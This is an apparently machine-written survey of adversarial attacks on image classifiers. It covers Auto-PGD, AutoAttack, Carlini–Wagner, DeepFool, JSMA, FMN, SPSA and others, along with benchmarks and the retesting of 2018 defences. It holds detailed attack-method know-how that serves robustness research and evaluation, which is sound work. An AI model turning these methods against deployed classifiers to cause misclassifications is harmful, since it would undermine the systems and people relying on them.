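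A defence's apparent robustness can depend on the loss used in the attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against their improved PGD with cross-entropy. The same method with the untargeted DLR loss and five random restarts reduced its accuracy to 0.49%.

### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

The improved method, Auto-PGD (APGD), removes the need to choose a step size. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often levels off after a few iterations, so running it longer achieves little. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and shortens them when progress stalls.

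It checks progress at fixed points in the run, which for 100 iterations fall after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since.

At the first checkpoint, Auto-PGD keeps the original step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps increased the loss. After halving the step size, it returns to the best point found so far. Auto-PGD also adds momentum to each update. It weights the move that ordinary PGD would make by 0.75 and the previous move by 0.25, then projects the result back into the budget.

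Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step rule. Average accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR, compared with 54.84% under the best single PGD setting with cross-entropy.

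AutoAttack combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two attacks that work differently:

| Part | Search | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | untargeted, fixed budget | 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | aimed at 9 classes in turn | 100 iterations per class |
| FAB | minimum-norm, aimed at 9 classes in turn | 100 iterations per class |
| Square Attack | random search using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

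On CIFAR-10, the nine targets cover every wrong class. On ImageNet, they are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks finds any misclassification within the budget.

In tests on 49 published models, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. In 13 cases the drop was more than 10 points. Because AutoAttack's settings are fixed, researchers can't weaken the test by tuning it badly, though some leave out some of its attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits the FAB attack as too weak to matter for the models it tests.

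RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is the standard benchmark that uses AutoAttack. It also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular model, and lists the lowest accuracy found for each model. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking allows each pixel to change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The leading model there dates from 2024 and used 300 million synthetic images in training. According to RobustBench, it classifies 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% under attack. A network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on ordinary images and 0.0% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model classifies 42.66% correctly under the same budget. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters.

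Sources differ on which model is most robust on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse first, with a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack. But an attack that used a substitute for part of the model's gradient cut this score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second. The lower figure is the better guide because one successful attack is enough to show that a model is not robust on a given image.

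Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate than conventionally trained networks of the same or similar design.

### Attacks built for a chosen class

The margin loss can fail in targeted attacks because it compares the target class with whichever other class currently has the highest logit. Lowering that logit may let a third class overtake it, and the two classes can then alternate as the model's prediction without the target ever becoming the prediction.

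*Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) looked for this cycling in 512 CIFAR-10 images. On one adversarially trained model, 226 of the images had at least one perturbation budget at which the prediction switched to the same class ten or more times during an attack. On another model, 265 did.

Their remedy, the minimal difference (MD) loss, adds up the amounts by which other classes exceed the target:

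L_MD = Σᵢ max(0, zᵢ + c − z_t)

The constant c is tiny and only breaks ties. Suppose the target's logit is 3 and the others are 5, 4.9 and 1. The margin loss only pushes down the 5, while the MD loss pushes down both the 5 and the 4.9 and doesn't affect the 1. With the MD loss, Auto-PGD found between 0.5% and 12.3% more targeted adversarial examples on average, depending on the dataset and model.

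Lin and colleagues also object to projection. A gradient step may point out of the allowed range, and clipping it afterwards can undo the very changes that were helping. Their constrained gradient descent (CGD) lets the search leave the range temporarily and adds a penalty for doing so. For each pixel, the overrun is the distance by which it exceeds its limits, and the attacker minimises

w · L_MD + (1 − w) · Σ overrun²

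If the perturbation exceeds a threshold, the method halves w to give the penalty more weight. The threshold moves closer to ε as the attack proceeds. CGD also uses the size of each gradient entry, which sign steps discard. Ozbulak and colleagues had already found that the iterative sign attack, which discards these sizes, needed more iterations than the other attacks they compared in ImageNet tests with equal total perturbation.

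At every iteration, CGD rounds and clips a copy of the image and tests whether the classifier assigns that copy to the target class. It is still a fixed-budget attack because the penalty is zero anywhere inside the range, so smaller perturbations are not rewarded.

CGD found 0.3% to 1.3% more targeted examples on average than Auto-PGD with the same MD loss, in 11% to 19% less time. Most of the improvement over older targeted attacks therefore seems to come from the loss. The comparison somewhat favours CGD, because Lin and colleagues tuned its starting threshold for each defence but ran Auto-PGD without similar tuning.

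## Gradient attacks that minimise the perturbation

A minimum-norm attack minimises the perturbation with misclassification as the constraint, rather than a limit on the perturbation's size. This constraint is awkward to handle because a neural network's decision boundary has no simple formula, and the attacks in this section differ mainly in how they deal with it.

All of these attacks give only upper bounds on the true minimum distance, so when two succeed on the same input, the smaller distance is the better estimate. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) compares the search to looking for bugs in software, where finding none doesn't prove there are none.

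### Penalty methods

The oldest approach adds the size of the perturbation to the loss and minimises the total. Szegedy and colleagues used it in 2013 to turn photographs into "ostriches". For a target class t, they minimised

c · ‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, t)

where L is the cross-entropy loss. The attack takes its name from their optimiser, L-BFGS, which uses a series of gradients to estimate how the function curves and can keep pixels within their valid range. The constant c sets how heavily size counts. The attacker repeats the search with different values of c and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

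Cross-entropy keeps falling after the target class has the highest score, so the result is very sensitive to c. In the earlier three-class example, the nearest point of B is 0.2 away in ℓ2. With c = 1, the minimum of the L-BFGS objective for B is about 0.49 from the original input, more than twice as far as necessary. The minimum lies on the boundary only when c is about 6.2, and any larger c leaves the input in class A.

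Carlini and Wagner kept the two-part objective but replaced the loss:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ )

With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's, and it stays at zero once the target's logit is the highest. Only the distance is then left to minimise, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out.

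In the three-class example, the shortest way to B is along the direction (0.6, 0.8). After a distance s, B's logit is 5s − 1 and A's is 0, so the objective is s² + c(1 − 5s) until the two logits are equal. Its slope is zero at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the search stops at s = 0.1, where B's logit is still 0.5 below A's. The search reaches the boundary at s = 0.2 only if c is at least 0.08. Any larger c gives the same result, because f is zero beyond the boundary and going further only adds distance.

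With κ = 1, which requires a lead of 1, c must be at least 0.16 for the attack on B to succeed.

In a neural network, a large c may lead the search to cross the boundary farther from the original input than necessary, because the first steps follow f almost alone. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of objectives, they tried 20 values of c by binary search and took 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image and target.

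They compared seven versions of f, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. Versions based on probabilities tended to do badly. One penalised target probabilities below 0.5. At the original image this probability is nearly flat, so c has to be huge (about a million on average) before the search moves at all. Once the probability starts to rise, the same c overwhelms the distance term. A logit changes much more evenly, so a single value of c can suit the whole search.

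Carlini and Wagner write the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w. This keeps every pixel value in the valid range, between 0 and 1, without clipping.

The ℓ∞ norm needs a different penalty because it depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, gradient descent reduces one while the other grows, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1 and lower it by 10% each time all changes fall below it. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ attack could produce any desired label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel's brightness.

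Carlini and Wagner's main test case was defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It makes the logits about 100 times larger, so the gradients of the probabilities round to zero, much as they did in the three-class example when the logits were multiplied by 1,000. L-BFGS and DeepFool (described below) both failed against it, but their attack succeeded on every image. For random targets on MNIST, the attack's mean ℓ2 distance was 2.2 on the distilled network and 1.76 on an ordinary one, so the defence had moved the boundaries very little.

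### DeepFool and repeated linearisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, avoid the search over c by treating the network as if it were linear. For a linear classifier, the nearest boundary has an exact formula. Let y be the class that the network gives the original image. For every other class k, the attack computes

gap: gₖ = z_y − zₖ

direction: wₖ = ∇ₓzₖ − ∇ₓz_y

estimated distance: gₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂

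It picks the class with the smallest estimated distance and moves straight to that boundary, by

r = gₖ · wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂²

In the three-class example, the estimates match the distances found earlier, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. DeepFool picks B and moves the input by (3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16). This single step is the exact minimum because the classifier is linear. B only ties with the original class at that point, so the attack multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary, which puts B ahead by 0.02.

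A neural network's decision boundaries curve, so the first step usually misses the boundary. DeepFool recomputes the gradients at the new point and steps again until the class changes. It may aim at a different class each time, which suits an untargeted attack. The method also works for other norms if wₖ is measured differently. For ℓ∞ it divides the gap by ‖wₖ‖₁, which gives the correct distance of 1/7 for B.

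On a small MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds and found slightly larger perturbations. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM at the smallest budget that caused errors on 90% of images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the minimum. It also stops at the first misclassified point it finds, without trying to move closer to the original image. Carlini and Wagner's later attack, using the easiest target for each image, had a mean ℓ2 distance of 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. A researcher who relied on DeepFool would therefore have overestimated the distance needed for misclassification on CIFAR-10 fivefold.

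### JSMA and the fewest pixels

The ℓ0 norm counts changed pixels, and a count has no useful gradient. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) deals with this by choosing pixels greedily. It comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class's output F with respect to every pixel. For a target t, the attack scores the effect of brightening pixel i as

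S(i) = 0 if ∂F_t/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0

S(i) = ∂F_t/∂xᵢ · |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ| otherwise

where both sums run over every class j except t. A pixel scores well if brightening it raises the target and lowers the other classes taken together. A second map with the inequalities reversed finds pixels to darken.

On MNIST, the attack picks the best pair of pixels, changes both and recomputes the map. It stops when the network outputs the target, the number of changed pixels reaches a limit, or no pixels are left to change. Papernot and colleagues reached the target in 97% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

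The outputs F can be probabilities or logits. Probabilities sum to 1, so the other classes' derivatives sum to the negative of the target's, and the score is the square of the target's derivative. With logits, the rule can reject useful changes. In the three-class example, raising x₂ is the most efficient way to reach B, since it adds 4 to B's logit for each unit of change. But it also adds 8 to C's, so x₂ gets a score of zero and the attack changes x₁ instead, even though C's logit is too low for the increase to matter. Scoring pixels in pairs makes such rejections less common, because one pixel's effect can offset the other's.

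JSMA is targeted by design, because its score is defined only for a chosen target class t. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, made an untargeted version by swapping the two saliency maps. It brightens the pixels that most reduce the model's output for the true class, and stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image. This took one or two more iterations than the original attack did with each image's easiest target. Another version considers every class, and both brightening and darkening pixels, at each step. It changed 14.9 pixels on average on MNIST.

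JSMA's search over pairs becomes impractical for large images. An ImageNet photograph in Carlini and Wagner's tests has about 268,000 colour values, so each step would have to consider about 2³⁶ pairs. Their ℓ0 attack instead starts with every pixel free to change, runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least to the error, and repeats until the ℓ2 attack fails. With random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, while the two forms of JSMA changed 45 and 56.

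Wiyatno and Xu disagree with Carlini and Wagner about whether JSMA works against defensive distillation. Both groups found that the version based on probabilities fails. Carlini and Wagner report that the logit version also fails, but Wiyatno and Xu reached the target class on at least 95% of images with it. They note the conflict but do not explain it.

### Changing the radius during the search

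Other attacks keep the projected steps of PGD but change the budget as they run. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack, takes a gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to length ε. If the result is adversarial, DDN reduces ε for the next step; otherwise, it increases ε. A single run can therefore approach the decision boundary without a separate search over budgets.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended this idea to all four norms. Their attack, FMN, minimises a loss L, which is the margin loss from the previous section with its sign reversed. L is therefore negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. The full procedure is:

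```
input:  image x, loss L, norm p, number of steps K
        radius rates γ_0 and γ_K, step sizes α_0 and α_K

δ ← 0,  ε ← 0,  best ← none

for k = 1 to K:
    loss ← L(x + δ)
    g    ← gradient of L at x + δ
    γ    ← γ_K + ½(γ_0 − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))
    α    ← α_K + ½(α_0 − α_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

    if loss ≥ 0:                         (no error here)
        if best = none:
            ε ← ‖δ‖_p + loss / ‖g‖_q     (estimate the boundary)
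        else:
            ε ← ε(1 + γ)                 (widen slightly)
    else:                                (error found)
        if best = none or ‖δ‖_p ≤ ‖best‖_p:
            best ← δ
        ε ← min(ε(1 − γ), ‖best‖_p)      (tighten)

    δ ← δ − α · g / ‖g‖_2                (gradient step)
    δ ← projection of δ onto ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x            (keep pixels valid)

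return x + best, or failure if best = none
```

The norm q in the boundary estimate is the dual of p, so it is ℓ2 when p = 2, ℓ1 when p = ∞ and ℓ∞ when p = 1. For ℓ0, projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

In the three-class example with ℓ2, the first estimate is 1/5 = 0.2, the exact distance to B. When the boundary is curved, the estimate is inexact and later updates correct it. If the attack has found an error at size 0.21 and γ is 0.05, it reduces ε to 0.1995, where no error exists. It then increases ε to about 0.2095, finds an error and reduces ε again. With a fixed γ, ε would keep oscillating by about 5%. Because γ decays, the oscillations shrink and ε settles near 0.2.

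FMN shortens a perturbation only if it exceeds ε, whereas DDN always rescales it to exactly ε. DDN's rescaling works badly for sparse changes. FMN also uses logits instead of cross-entropy, so it is less likely to stall when the network is very confident.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other attacks on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 inputs and 1,000 queries per input. FMN's advantage was clearest in ℓ1. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, its median distance was 3.04, compared with 3.75 and 4.79 for the other attacks tested in ℓ1. In ℓ2, the five attacks had similar median distances on that model, from 0.61 to 0.67. FMN often came within 10% of its final result after 10 to 30 queries.

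The same experiments show that an attack's upper bound on the minimum distance can be loose. On an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, Carlini and Wagner's attack found a median ℓ2 distance of 4.22, while FMN found 1.23. The Carlini–Wagner search used nine values of c and at most 250 steps for each, far fewer than in the original tests. On another defended MNIST model, DDN found a smaller distance than FMN, 0.79 compared with 0.94.

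Mura and colleagues later made FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule interchangeable, and tuned each combination to the model under attack by minimising the median distance. This produced smaller perturbations on 12 robust models. They also dropped the boundary estimate and started with no limit on ε. The search then needs more queries at first, but the final result hardly changed in preliminary tests.

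The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), one of the four parts of AutoAttack, stays close to the decision boundary throughout. At each step it treats the boundary as flat, as DeepFool does, and moves to the nearest point on it or slightly past it. Unlike DeepFool, it continues after finding a misclassified image and pulls the search back towards the original. It needs gradients for every class at every step, which makes it slow when there are many classes. Its "targeted" version aims at one class at a time but accepts any misclassification, so an attacker who needs a particular label can't rely on it.

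Scionis and colleagues converted Auto-PGD in a similar way. Their APGD_min estimates the initial radius as FMN does, then shrinks it after a success and enlarges it after a failure. It keeps Auto-PGD's checkpoints but restarts from the smallest adversarial example found so far and scales its step size with the radius.

### Changing the multiplier

Carlini and Wagner's constant c is a multiplier that weights misclassification against distance. Their attack restarts for every new value of c. The augmented Lagrangian method for adversarial attacks (ALMA) adjusts the multiplier during a single run, raising it while the input is correctly classified and lowering it once the attack has succeeded. For squared ℓ2 distance to B in the three-class example, the multiplier should settle at 0.08, the smallest value of c that worked before. ALMA also has a second penalty, which it strengthens when progress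 towards misclassification stalls.

Primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) updates the perturbation by gradient descent and the multiplier by gradient ascent, both together. The proximal version, PDPGD, handles norms without a smooth gradient. It takes a gradient step on the loss alone, then applies an exact formula that accounts for the norm. For ℓ1, this formula moves every component of the perturbation towards zero by the same amount and sets any component smaller than that in magnitude to exactly zero.

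For ℓ0, the σ-zero attack replaces the count of changed inputs with a smooth approximation, the sum of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), so that it can follow a gradient towards fewer changes. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, and a change of 0.001 counts as 0.001. The attack also sets changes below a cutoff to zero, raising the cutoff after a success and lowering it after a failure.

| Attack | Norms | How it handles the constraint |
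|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | ℓ2 | repeats the search with different penalties |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | repeats the search with different penalties |
| DeepFool | ℓ2, extends to others | jumps to the nearest linearised boundary |
| JSMA | ℓ0 | changes the highest-scoring pixels until it succeeds |
| DDN | ℓ2 | adapts the radius |
| FMN | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | adapts the radius |
| APGD_min | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | adapts the radius |
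| FAB | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | follows the linearised boundary |
| ALMA | ℓ1, ℓ2 | adapts the multiplier |
| PDGD | ℓ2 | adapts the multiplier |
| PDPGD | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | adapts the multiplier |
| σ-zero | ℓ0 | smooths the count and adapts a cutoff |

### How close the attacks come

New attacks usually beat older ones in the papers that introduce them, but those papers use different models, budgets and code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same rules, using code from six public libraries and from the attacks' original authors. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models, some of them undefended. Each attack had at most 2,000 passes through the model per input, counting forward and backward passes separately, and the benchmark kept the best example found at any point. All the attacks were untargeted. For fixed-budget attacks,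 the benchmark searched for the smallest ε at which they succeeded.

The comparison uses the curves of accuracy against ε described earlier, known as robustness–perturbation curves. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller. Nobody knows the true curve, so Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack found for each input and treat the resulting curve as the best available. They call an attack's score its optimality:

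optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area for the best curve)

Here ρ₀ is the model's ordinary accuracy, and ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the best curve reaches zero. All areas are computed up to ε₀. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best curve everywhere, and 0% if it finds no errors below ε₀.

Suppose a model classifies three inputs correctly, and two attacks find these distances:

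| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Second attack | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Best of both | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each attack scores 80%, and the two together score 100% by definition. If a third attack then finds an error at 0.1 for input 2, the score of each original attack drops to 67% and their combined score to 83%, although their own results have not changed. Optimality therefore depends on which attacks are tested. A score near 100% means that no tested attack did much better, but the true minimum perturbations could still be much smaller than those the attack found.

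In AttackBench, σ-zero came first for ℓ0 on both datasets, scoring 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. DDN came first for ℓ2. For ℓ1, PDPGD came first on CIFAR-10 with 93.2% and just behind Auto-PGD on ImageNet. For ℓ∞, a version of Auto-PGD that targets several classes in turn came first, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. A good fixed-budget attack that searches over ε can thus compete with minimum-norm attacks, though it often takes longer. DeepFool did poorly, scoring 40.6% or less for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 in two of the libraries.

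Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the length of the step, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. (Several of the winners are also the benchmark authors' own work. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio helped to create σ-zero, and Rony is the lead author of DDN. The code is public, so others can repeat the comparison.)

Differences between implementations were sometimes larger than differences between attacks. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller perturbation budgets. For ℓ∞ on ImageNet, though, the original code scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses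 the DLR loss. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the benchmark, recommends auditing an implementation before trusting its results.

Limiting every attack to 2,000 passes also disadvantages some methods. Carlini and Wagner's attack normally takes thousands of steps for each value of c, but the benchmark had to fit the whole search within that limit. The attack's low rank is therefore weak evidence of what it could find with more time.

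### Combining the attacks

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, because different attacks do best on different inputs. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis and colleagues therefore combine attacks. They tested 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 inputs for each model and norm. Their pool of attacks contained the seven in the table above from DDN onwards, leaving out FAB, as well as runs from random starting points and runs aimed at particular classes.

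For each input, an ensemble's result is the smallest distance that any of its members finds. To build an ensemble, they start with no attacks and repeatedly give more queries to whichever run would raise average optimality most per extra query. They chose the allocations on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The largest ensemble uses 12,000 queries per input, counting both forward and backward passes.

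Each run of AutoAttack gives accuracy at only one budget, so for comparison Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. The table gives the results for the 13 held-out models, and its last two columns count the models on which the ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack.

| Norm | Mean optimality, ensemble | Mean optimality, AutoAttack | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual ε |
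|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 97.8% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 99.2% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The improvement is clearest in ℓ2, where one ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget but only 15.5% under the ensemble. The two methods are nearly equal in ℓ∞, the norm that most defences and benchmarks use, with AutoAttack stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points at its usual budget. AutoAttack also always needed fewer queries at that single budget, between 192 and 7,006 depending on the model and norm. The ensemble is the better choice for measuring the whole curve or for working in ℓ1 or ℓ2, and it is the only one of the two that covers ℓ0.

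Scionis and colleagues also rank defences by the area under their curves, which avoids choosing one value of ε. The ranking depends heavily on the norm. One CIFAR-10 model, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, ranked first of 20 in ℓ∞ but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2.

The distances are upper bounds, so extra queries can only lower a curve. Scionis and colleagues therefore reject a new defence without further testing if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000. This is sound as long as the established defence's curve is close to its true position, since a stronger attack could lower that curve too.

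Every attack in the pool follows gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could resist all of them and appear robust even when adversarial examples lie close to the original inputs. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles do not evaluate such defences faithfully. Attacks that use only a model's outputs could be added to the pool, since the method needs only the distances an attack finds and the number of queries it makes.

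## Attacks with estimated or substituted gradients

All the attacks so far follow the model's true input gradient. An attacker who can only query the model can't compute this gradient. Even with a full copy of the model, an attacker may lack a usable gradient, either because the model includes a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression, or because following the gradient doesn't cause a misclassification. In these cases, the attacker can follow a pseudo-gradient instead.

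Jia and colleagues use the term "pseudo-gradient" for an attack that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call "gradient-free". Both descriptions are fair, because the attack follows a gradient estimated from the model's outputs but never differentiates the model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, call a similar procedure "pseudo back propagation". Other attacks replace the part of the model that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation, then differentiate the result. This pseudo-gradient is a substitute for the true gradient, and computing it usually requires the model's weights.

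### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients if they mislead or stall an attack even though adversarial examples exist. In the three-class example, multiplying the logits by 1,000 masked the gradients by making the model extremely confident.

Rounding can do the same. Suppose the original three-class classifier first rounds each input to one decimal place. Small changes around the starting point (0, 0) do not change the rounded input, so the gradient is exactly zero. But (0.16, 0.16) rounds to (0.2, 0.2), where B's logit is 0.4 and A's is 0, so the classifier outputs B. An adversarial example therefore still exists at almost the same distance as before.

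Uesato and colleagues point out that any classifier loses its gradient if it outputs only its top class, even though its predictions stay the same. Random preprocessing makes the gradient vary from one query to the next, and a long chain of computations can shrink it to almost nothing. Gradient masking can also arise by accident, for example from training against one-step attacks.

A model's "obscurity" to an attack is the gap between the model's true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves. Nobody can compute the worst case exactly for a large network, but if a stronger attack achieves a higher loss, the gap is at least the difference between the two attacks' losses.

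### SPSA, step by step

The attack uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method from 1992 that changes every input at once in a random direction. For an untargeted attack, Uesato and colleagues minimise the margin loss with its sign reversed:

f(x) = z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

A targeted attack can use the targeted margin loss in the same way. Starting from a random point within ε of the original image x₀, each iteration goes as follows:

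1. Draw n random directions v₁ to vₙ. Every entry of a direction is +1 or −1, with equal probability.
2. For each direction, query the model at xₖ + hvᵢ and xₖ − hvᵢ, where h is a small step.
3. Turn each pair of answers into an estimate, gᵢ = vᵢ · [f(xₖ + hvᵢ) − f(xₖ − hvᵢ)] / 2h.
4. Average the n estimates to get ĝ, and move downhill to x′ = xₖ − αĝ.
5. Set xₖ₊₁ to the point closest to x′ that lies within ε of x₀ and has valid pixel values.

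(The formulas in the paper contain slips. One adds the gradient although the aim is to minimise f, one of the two queries lacks its iteration number, and the projection measures distance from x₀ when it should measure distance from x′.)

In the three-class example, B is the closest rival to A near the origin, so f = 1 − 3x₁ − 4x₂ and the true gradient is (−3, −4). With h = 0.01, two directions give these estimates:

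| Direction v | f at +hv | f at −hv | Slope along v | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.93 | 1.07 | −7 | (−7, −7) |
| (1, −1) | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1 | (1, −1) |

Their average is (−3, −4), the true gradient. With α = 0.03, the first step from the origin reaches (0.09, 0.12), where f is still 0.25. The second would reach (0.18, 0.24), but with an ℓ∞ bound of ε = 0.15, projection moves the input back to (0.15, 0.15). There f is −0.05, so the classifier outputs B. The two steps took eight queries.

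The average was exact only because the two directions were neither equal nor opposite. Two random directions are equal or opposite half the time, and the average is then (−7, −7) or (1, −1). In general, the estimate for one input is its true derivative plus noise, which is the sum of all the other inputs' derivatives, each with a random sign. For an MNIST image with 784 equally important pixels, the noise from a single direction is about 28 times as large as the true derivative. Averaging n directions divides the noise by √n, so it takes about 783 directions, or 1,566 queries, to reduce the noise to the size of the true derivative.

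An attack can often succeed with much noisier estimates. If f is linear, a step based on a single direction v never increases it, because the step changes f by −αs², where s is the slope along v. In the example, a step based on (1, 1) alone lowers f by 49α, and one based on (1, −1) lowers it by α.

Uesato and colleagues prioritized reliability over efficiency, so they averaged 8,192 directions per step for up to 100 steps. The algorithm as written therefore allows over 1.6 million queries per image, though many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. Smaller batches can be enough. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, SPSA cut accuracy from 94.5% to below 5% with 2,048 queries.

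The size of h matters when the model rounds its inputs. In the rounding example, h = 0.01 gives no information at the origin because both queries round to (0, 0). With h = 0.1, the two directions again give (−3, −4). A large enough finite step can therefore cross a flat patch where the derivative is zero.

### The defences that fell in 2018

Uesato and colleagues used these ideas to retest five published defences. They allowed perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

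| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the earlier kind of test | Accuracy in the new test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% | gradients averaged over random choices |
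| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

PixelDefend uses a model of what images normally look like to adjust an input before classifying it. The adjustment takes many steps, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through those steps. SPSA avoids this problem by using only the final outputs. Attacking PixelDefend this way took so much computation that the researchers tested only 100 images, and they note that a longer search might find more errors.

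The denoiser is a different case because it did not mask gradients, although its figures look similar. It is a neural network that cleans an image before classification, and it had won a 2017 competition among defences. Every part of it is differentiable, so ordinary PGD could attack the denoiser and classifier together. The attackers in the earlier test had instead computed gradients only on the classifier, hoping that the resulting images would also fool the complete system.

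Adversarial training remained effective against SPSA, which succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is decent evidence that the model's gradients were informative.

### Fewer queries

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to change one input at a time:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)] / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. In the three-class example, this takes four queries and gives exactly (−3, −4). An MNIST image takes 1,568. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet network with 268,203 input values, one gradient takes 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds each, that is about an hour and a half for a single step.

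ZOO makes this practical by updating only 128 randomly chosen values at a time. On ImageNet it also searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 × 32 colour pixels, which it enlarges to fit the image, so it has 3,072 values to optimize instead of 268,203. It otherwise follows Carlini and Wagner's attack. Without access to the logits, it uses the logarithms of the probabilities, whose differences equal the differences between logits.

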